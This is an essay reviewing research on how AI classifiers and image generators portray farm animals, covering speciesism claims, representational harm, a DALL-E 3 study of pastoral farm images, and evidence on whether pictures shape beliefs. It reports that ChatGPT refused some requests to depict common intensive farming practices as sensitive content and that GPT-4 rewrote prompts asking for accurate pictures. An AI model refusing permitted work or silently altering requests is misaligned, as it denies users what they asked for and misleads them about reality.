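It is also unclear why this gap should count as speciesist. The experiment compared hens with hens and pigs with pigs, so the groups differed in housing, not species. If classifiers did just as badly on dogs in crowded kennels, the likely cause would be unfamiliar settings. Hagendorff and colleagues could answer that people keep pigs and hens in such places far more often than dogs, so a weakness that applies to every species would still affect farmed animals most.

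Failing to recognise an animal is also different from valuing it less. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that language models reliably recognised speciesist statements but often failed to condemn them.

### Is it like face recognition?

The reply compares the farm gap with the lower accuracy of face recognition systems for Black people. Researchers have proposed technical explanations for that difference, including how cameras capture light from different skin tones, but people still widely regard it as a bias that developers should fix.

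A person whom such a system misidentifies can suffer directly, for example by being wrongly arrested, whereas a hen does not use the classifier, and in most imaginable cases no decision about her depends on whether it recognises her. The farm gap therefore doesn't seem to cause what Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, call an allocational harm, meaning the unfair loss of opportunities or resources.

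They contrast it with representational harm, in which a system's output affects how people see a social group and therefore the group's standing in society. One form is erasure, where a system fails to name the members of a group or things closely tied to it. Erasure can harm people who don't use the system. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists both the people in the pictures and those who read the captions as people a captioning system can harm. Both papers discuss only people, but the idea could extend to animals. A hen could be worse off if captions that leave hens out made people less concerned about them, even though she can't feel insulted by a caption.

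Face recognition may not be the best comparison, though. A Black person's face stays the same from one place to another, while a hen moves from the group the system classifies accurately to the group it doesn't when someone carries her from a field into a shed. Katzman and colleagues give a closer example of erasure, in which a system names objects more accurately in pictures from the global North than in pictures from the global South. The objects belong to the same classes but have different surroundings, and many people would consider the difference in accuracy unfair. This example still differs from the farm case because people in the global South may also want to use the system, so its errors can disadvantage them directly.

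Katzman and colleagues give each side of the dispute some support. They say researchers often treat unequal performance as obviously wrong without tying it to a concrete harm, which is a fair criticism of the farm argument. They also say that if a gap between groups shrinks when researchers remove pictures of partly hidden faces, the hidden faces are probably the cause, rather than something more morally worrying. This suggests that the explanation for a gap matters more than the reply implies.

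More accurate recognition would not necessarily help the animals. Farms could use it to find sick pigs sooner, but they could also use it to keep more pigs with fewer staff. Katzman and colleagues note that people face a similar problem, because a system that recognises members of a group more reliably can expose them to surveillance.

The clearest victims of the gap might be blind people who use image tagging systems to get descriptions of pictures. If a system described a photograph of a packed broiler shed without mentioning chickens, they would miss the information that Hagendorff and colleagues want consumers to have. This harm would not depend on a search engine or on any theory about animals, but no one seems to have measured how often such omissions happen.

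### How an image generator portrays farms

Image generators are a more direct test of whether AI spreads a false impression of farming, because they show people pictures of farms. Sheng and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, the model ChatGPT then used to make pictures. They combined two types of farm (dairy and pig), three wordings, and four location options (three countries, or no country named), each with and without an instruction not to rewrite the prompt. They generated 100 pictures from each of the 48 resulting prompts.

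The prompts asked for a farm, a "typical" farm, or a picture that accurately showed the reality of most such farms. When no country was named and prompt rewriting was left on, the first two prompts almost always produced outdoor scenes. Asking for an accurate picture made little difference, as 94% of the dairy pictures and 91% of the pig pictures still showed animals outdoors.

When instructed not to rewrite prompts, GPT-4 left nearly all the simpler ones unchanged, and most of the resulting pictures showed animals indoors. It still rewrote the prompts for pictures that reflected reality, and 77% of those dairy pictures and 81% of those pig pictures were outdoor scenes. So even people who explicitly asked for an accurate picture would usually have got a pastoral one.

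The table shows what happened when the prompt named a country and the instruction prevented rewriting.

| Farm and country | What the figures count | "A … farm" | "A typical … farm" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, United States | Cows with pasture | 4% | 10% | Under 3% |
| Dairy, Germany | Cows with pasture | 6% | 15% | 50% in 2012, projected to be 5% by 2025 |
| Dairy, New Zealand | Cows with pasture | 29% | 57% | 99% |
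| Pigs, United States | Pigs kept indoors | 95% | 89% | 98–99% |
| Pigs, Spain | Pigs kept indoors | 84% | 75% | 95% |
| Pigs, Australia | Pigs kept indoors | 76% | 65% | About 90% |

Without rewriting, DALL-E 3's pictures put the three dairy countries in the right order but showed far too few cows on pasture in New Zealand. With rewriting, 90 to 100% of the dairy pictures were pastoral in every country, so the same default was roughly right for New Zealand and very wrong for the United States.

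Sheng and colleagues conclude that the bias seems to come mainly from the rewriting rather than from unbalanced image collections, the cause Hagendorff and colleagues had predicted. Training data could still be an indirect cause if GPT-4 learned about farms from idealised descriptions.

OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4 could also be the cause of the pastoral pictures, but the company has not published them in full. ChatGPT refused some requests to depict common intensive farming practices because it classified them as sensitive content. A rule against showing cruelty to animals could hide the conditions in which most farm animals live. Sheng and colleagues call the pictures disinformation, which they define as deliberate, but they acknowledge that they can only speculate about why the pictures are pastoral.

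It is unclear how far the findings apply to other generators. In a pilot test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 mostly produced close-ups of one to three animals, which show little of their housing. OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and no one seems to have repeated the study with its successors.

### Do such pictures change what people believe?

It is still conjecture that classifier errors affect image search. Sentient Media obscured this by reporting that image searches for pigs brought up associations with words such as "porker" and "livestock". Hagendorff and colleagues had found those words in the labels of image datasets, not in search results. If a search for "pig" returned only pigs in fields, the cause might not be the classifier, since the web may contain more such pictures. There is better evidence that AI-generated pictures can reach search results. Sheng and colleagues describe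 how such pictures of baby peacocks, which look very different from real ones, came to dominate Google's image results.

The setting of a picture affects how people judge the animal in it. Busch, Gauly and colleagues (2019), in *Does picture background matter?*, pasted a happy-looking pig and an unhappy-looking one into two pens, one with straw and one with a slatted floor. They asked 1,019 German residents to rate the pigs on qualities such as health and happiness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average rating was 2.73 on straw and 3.49 on slats, a difference of 0.76. Changing the pig's expression made a difference of only 0.45, and people rated even the unhappy pig on straw better than the happy pig on slats. The slatted pen also had dirtier walls, which may explain some of the effect.

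But Busch and colleagues asked about the pig in the picture, not about how most pigs live. The closest evidence on general beliefs concerns gender. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) examined how online pictures and text represent men and women. According to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, the researchers asked 450 people to look up occupations on Google News or Google Images and then say which gender they associated with each. Those who searched for images were more likely to report gender biases.

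A similar effect on beliefs about farms is plausible but may depend on what people already know. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* tested the effect of image results with professions that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig maker), so that participants would have little prior knowledge of who does them. Farming is more familiar. In *Brazilian Citizens' Opinions and Attitudes about Farm Animal Production Systems*, 81% of 479 participants believed that laying hens in Brazil live in cages or intensive confinement, 56 to 63% believed the same of sows, depending on the stage of breeding, and 23% believed it of beef cattle. The internet was a main source of information for 65% of participants, so idealised pictures online had evidently not convinced most of them that hens roam free.

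People may also choose to stay poorly informed. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research in developed countries, describes consumers as confused about farming but also reports that many avoid learning how farm animals live. More realistic pictures might have little effect on these people. The review also reports that, in the European Union, knowledge of animal welfare was a better predictor of how important people thought the issue was than social or demographic factors were. But this doesn't show that information makes people care, since those who already care may seek out more of it.

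Sheng and colleagues suggest that pastoral pictures could also lead people to buy fewer animal products, because those who discover how different real farms are may lose trust in the industry. They did not test how viewers reacted. Existing surveys are of limited help in connecting pictures, beliefs and purchases. According to *Socio-economic analysis of the EU citizens' attitudes toward farmed animal welfare*, the European Union's 2023 survey dropped earlier rounds' questions about what people knew of animal welfare and where they had learned it.
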